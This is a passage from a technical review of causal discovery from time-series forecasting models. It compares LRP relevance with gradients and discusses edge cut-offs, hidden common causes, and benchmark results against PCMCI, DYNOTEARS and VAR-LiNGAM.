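where $\widetilde\nabla_jf$ is the gradient with LRP's altered slopes. They treat $\tilde G_j$ as a monotone proxy for $G_j$, which means that inputs with more gradient energy should get higher scores. For each series, they then keep the $k$ inputs with the highest scores.

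Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a product that doesn't depend on the input's units. Converting rainfall from metres to millimetres, for example, shrinks the gradient by a factor of 1,000 but leaves the product unchanged. The product still depends on where zero lies, so Wang and colleagues first standardise each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose that a trained model forecasts a series from three independent, standardised Gaussian inputs:

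$$\hat f(x)=0.8x_1+0.1x_2+0.05x_3.$$

Only the first two inputs are real causes, so the third coefficient should be zero. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so each input's mean relevance is about 0.80 times its coefficient.

| Input | Real cause? | Squared gradient | Mean absolute relevance | Share of total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Yes | 0.64 | 0.64 | 84% |
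| $x_2$ | Yes | 0.01 | 0.08 | 11% |
| $x_3$ | No | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 5% |

All three scores are above zero, so applying the theorem's criterion directly to this model would include the false edge. The theorem concerns the true distribution, where the sensitivity to $x_3$ is exactly zero. Sensitivities in a trained network almost never are, so researchers need a cut-off, which the theorem does not provide. Keeping only the highest-scoring input misses a real cause, keeping the top two gives the right graph, and keeping all three adds the false edge.

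Wang and colleagues also tried keeping every input whose share of the relevance exceeds $1/(Lp)$, the share it would get if all the candidates had equal relevance. With only these three candidates, the threshold is 33% and only $x_1$ passes. If the model had 12 more inputs with scores of zero, the threshold would be 6.7% and the graph would be correct. With 47 more, it would be 2% and $x_3$ would pass too. In their experiments, the rule's precision fell as the window grew, as we would expect from the example.

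Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, choose the number of edges by testing the model. They mask every input outside a candidate graph, measure the forecast error and select the graph with the lowest value of

$$\sum_j\big[n\log(\mathrm{MSE}_j)+\lambda k_j\log n\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasts, $\mathrm{MSE}_j$ is the squared error for series $j$, $k_j$ is its number of causes and $\lambda$ is 0.4. Suppose that the three-input model has an error of 0.35 on 140 observations, few enough for chance alone to produce a coefficient of about 0.05. Dropping $x_3$ raises the first term by 1.0 and lowers the penalty by 2.0, so the rule drops it. Dropping $x_2$ as well would raise the first term by 3.9, so the rule keeps it, and the graph is right. With more data, chance coefficients of this size become rare. A false link that has another source, such as a hidden common cause,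 could still pass.

Muhammad and colleagues take their edge scores directly from a matrix inside the model instead of using attribution. The matrix's entries are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much each series can draw on each of the others, and they are learned along with the rest of the model. Turning these scores into a graph still requires a cut-off.

### Where relevance and gradients disagree

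Squared gradients and mean relevance rank the inputs of a linear model in the same order, but they can rank those of a nonlinear model differently. Suppose a fourth input acts like a switch, contributing −1 when it is below −0.1, 1 when it is above 0.1, and ten times its own value in between. A network with ReLU neurons and biases can compute this exactly. The slope is 10 in the middle range, where the input lies about 8% of the time, and 0 elsewhere. Since the altered slopes leave ReLU unchanged, LRP gives the same result here as gradient times input.

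| Input | Squared gradient | Mean absolute relevance | Average effect of raising the input by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, coefficient 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| $x_2$, coefficient 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| $x_3$, false link | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Switch | 8.0 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

The switch has the highest squared gradient and the second-largest effect when someone changes the inputs, but its relevance is as low as that of the false link. Mean relevance therefore does not always increase with the squared gradient. The switch's relevance is low because relevance multiplies the gradient by the input, and the switch has a nonzero gradient only where the input is close to zero.

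LRP's altered slopes can cause further disagreements. As the earlier normalisation examples showed, holding the divisor fixed can produce a positive LRP score where the gradient is zero, or a zero score where the gradient is nonzero. The theorem's "exactly when" holds for true gradients but not for LRP.

AttnLRP, which Wang and colleagues follow, also splits relevance equally between attention weights and values. Suppose the attention weights are constant and two inputs both have a coefficient of 0.5, but one reaches the forecast through one attention layer and the other through two. Half the relevance goes to the weights at each layer and never reaches the inputs, so the mean relevances are 0.20 and 0.10, even though the gradients are identical. A false link with a coefficient of 0.3 that passes through one layer would score 0.12 and outrank the real cause that passes through two. The transformers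 in these experiments have ordinary MLPs, but in a model with gated MLPs the same split would halve the relevance of each branch at every gate.

Wang and colleagues compared LRP scores with interventions on the model, but report no direct comparison with squared gradients. They raised each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the forecast. This change correlated strongly with relevance on both linear and nonlinear data, with closer agreement on the linear data. If a model has learned a linear function, gradient times input must agree with this intervention, so the linear result mainly shows that LRP's altered slopes did little harm. The nonlinear result is better evidence for the scores, though the simulated functions may not have included anything as abrupt as the switch.

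Using true gradients would bring the method closer to the theorem. *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data* (2022) and *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (2024) both obtain the graph from the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The 2022 method also recovers the sign of each effect, which an average of absolute relevance cannot show.

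### Results on simulated systems

Wang and colleagues tested their method on data from a simulator, so they knew the real graph. The basic system had ten series with linear effects, Gaussian noise and lags of up to five steps, and each series had about three causes. They also tried more series, longer lags, nonlinear effects and graphs that changed over time. The data contained 50,000 to one million time steps, and the transformer had one or four layers.

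The table compares the F1 scores with those of three established methods. PCMCI checks whether two series remain related after accounting for others, here using a test designed for linear relations. DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM fit linear models, and DYNOTEARS adds a penalty that favours few edges. In the last two rows, the data has one million time steps and the graph changes between segments, called regimes.

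| System | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Linear, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Effects from small neural networks, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Effects from small neural networks, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
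| Linear, 2 regimes | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Linear, 10 regimes | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

On the basic linear system, the transformer was no better than the simpler methods. It did much better with long lags, many nonlinear series or two regimes. For effects computed by small neural networks, PCMCI was close behind in one case and slightly ahead in the other, even with a linear test. (The published table for nonlinear systems with long lags repeats most of the baselines' linear results to the last digit, so it is not a reliable comparison.)

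More data helped, but not enough to make up for having more regimes. Between 50,000 and one million time steps, F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.79 with two regimes, but only from 0.20 to 0.25 with ten. These regimes had unrelated graphs, and the method needed much less data when only a few edges changed from one regime to the next.

The cut-off strongly affected the scores. Judging from the number of errors, Wang and colleagues kept exactly three causes per series, or 30 edges for ten series. The basic system has about 27.3 real edges on average, and the method found all of them. Because it had to report 30, about 2.7 had to be false, which explains its precision of 0.91. The rule also gave the transformer an advantage, because three is the simulator's average number of causes. PCMCI had no preset number of edges to report. It too found every real edge in the linear systems with an unchanging graph,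 but it added many false ones, which a stricter threshold might have removed.

Choosing the strongest edges across the whole system, instead of three per series, reduces this problem when some series have more causes than others. Wang and colleagues also found it useful to rank the inputs separately for each stretch of data. Real causes tended to rank consistently high, while the raw scores of strong causes varied more than those of weak ones. The scores were also biased towards the most recent time step, even when the real cause lay further back.

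### Depth, attention and other predictors

Relevance was much more useful than attention weights for recovering the causal graph from deep models. In one-layer transformers, attention weights gave fairly accurate graphs that agreed with those from LRP. In four-layer transformers, whose later layers work on mixtures of inputs, attention weights revealed little about the graph. Deeper models with LRP were more accurate on nonlinear systems and long lags, so a researcher who relied on attention weights would lose that accuracy.

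Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, calculate correlations from the last layer's attention matrix $A$, as $AA^\top$, and then test which pairs of tokens are still related after accounting for others. This produces a graph of the tokens in one sequence, which can mark where a hidden cause may be at work. Wang and colleagues' finding about raw attention weights does not refute this approach, but its theory assumes that each token has its own distinct output in the last layer and that every sequence came from a causal model.

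Wang and colleagues' theorem does not depend on the predictor being a transformer. They found that a simple convolutional network did about as well as the deep transformer in many settings. They also tested a two-layer MLP on a benchmark of air-quality, traffic and medical series. The graphs for these series are known because other networks generated the series from real recordings. The table gives the AUROC.

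| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Two-layer MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The transformer did worse than the MLP on two of the three datasets and worse than the method based on true gradients on all three. It had only one layer and one head, and Wang and colleagues trained it with a penalty on its gradients. These results therefore provide little evidence about reading a graph from a deep transformer with LRP.

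They also tried Chronos-2, a forecasting model trained on many kinds of time series, without further training. Its graphs for linear systems were only partly right, and it lacked a way to tell the variables apart. Adding a random vector to identify each variable made the graphs more accurate, and fine-tuning on the new data helped further. In *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery*, Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues (2026) instead pretrain networks to output the graph itself. This removes the attribution step but requires many training systems with known graphs.

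### Hidden causes and same-time effects

A hidden cause can create a strong link between two series that do not affect each other. Suppose that an unrecorded variable $H$ with a variance of 1 affects $X$ on Monday and $Y$ on Tuesday:

$$X_{\text{Mon}}=H+\epsilon_X,\qquad Y_{\text{Tue}}=H+\epsilon_Y,$$

where both noise terms also have a variance of 1. The best forecast of $Y$ from $X$ is $0.5X$. The squared gradient is 0.25, well above zero, although changing $X$ would do nothing to $Y$. Collecting more data makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise but does not move it towards zero. This example violates conditional exogeneity, because $H$ affects the target and is also related to an input that is not one of its causes.

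Wang and colleagues report that their method gets worse as the number of hidden variables increases, but the cut-off alone could explain the decline. The table shows their results, with the average number of real edges calculated from the reported errors and rounded.

| Hidden variables | Real edges among the recorded series | Edges reported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 30 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
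| 3 | 23 | 30 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 13 | 30 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The method found every real edge each time. The rule always reported 30 edges, so as the number of real edges fell, the number of false ones had to rise even if the ranking stayed perfect. DYNOTEARS, which can report fewer edges, kept an F1 of 0.93 with ten hidden variables. The experiment therefore does not show how often hidden causes misled the transformer. Muhammad and colleagues looked at the scores themselves and found that, in linear systems, a hidden cause raised the scores between the series it affected, but it had little effect in the simplified model of the atmosphere.

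Effects within a single time step cause similar errors. For example, rain may raise a river within hours, while the data is daily and the transformer's input covers only earlier days. If rainy days tend to follow each other, yesterday's rain helps to forecast today's river level, and the method may report an edge with a lag of one day even though the rain acts on the same day.

For both problems, Wang and colleagues pass the transformer's graph to a version of PCMCI designed to handle them. This second search is much faster because it starts from a small set of candidate edges, and the combination was more accurate than the transformer alone. However, when the search for hidden causes considers only the transformer's edges, it can remove false edges but cannot restore edges the transformer missed.

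### Two graphs, two tests

An F1 score against the simulator's graph tests whether the data graph is right, not whether the relevance scores are faithful to the model. In the example with the hidden cause, the model uses $X$ to forecast $Y$, and raising its $X$ input by 1 raises the forecast by 0.5. A faithful relevance score must reflect that link, but F1 counts the link as an error. A less faithful method that missed the link would get a higher F1.

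The very high F1 on the linear systems with a fixed graph is still informative. The model must have learned nearly the right relations, and LRP must have ranked the real causes near the top, because the model's errors and LRP's errors are unlikely to cancel so completely. A low F1 is harder to interpret. The score of 0.25 with ten regimes could mean that the model learned the wrong relations, that it learned the right ones but LRP ranked them incorrectly, or that no single graph could describe all ten regimes.

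Redden and colleagues explicitly present their graphs as descriptions of what a trained predictor relies on. They set one series to an extreme value at one time step and record how much each forecast changes and when. The largest change gives the strength of the edge, and its timing gives the lag. They apply this method to several kinds of network, including CausalFormer, which they treat as a black box. Because they change one series at a time, they can miss causes that act only in combination.

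Whether such a graph also describes the data depends on what the model learned. Training sometimes removes a false link. In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) show that when the real causes of an outcome are strongly correlated with each other, a simplified transformer can learn to rely almost entirely on them and ignore variables that are merely effects of the outcome. They studied a minimal causal chain, and their result does not rule out false links created by a hidden common cause.

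A simulator lets researchers run both tests on the same model. Comparing relevance with the effect of changing the model's inputs tests the explanation, and comparing those effects with the simulator's graph tests what the model learned. Wang and colleagues made the first comparison and measured F1 for the whole procedure, but they did not use the interventions to find the source of individual false edges. A false edge is LRP's error if changing the input has no effect on the forecast. If the change has a clear effect, the model has learned the link, and a better attribution method would also produce the edge.
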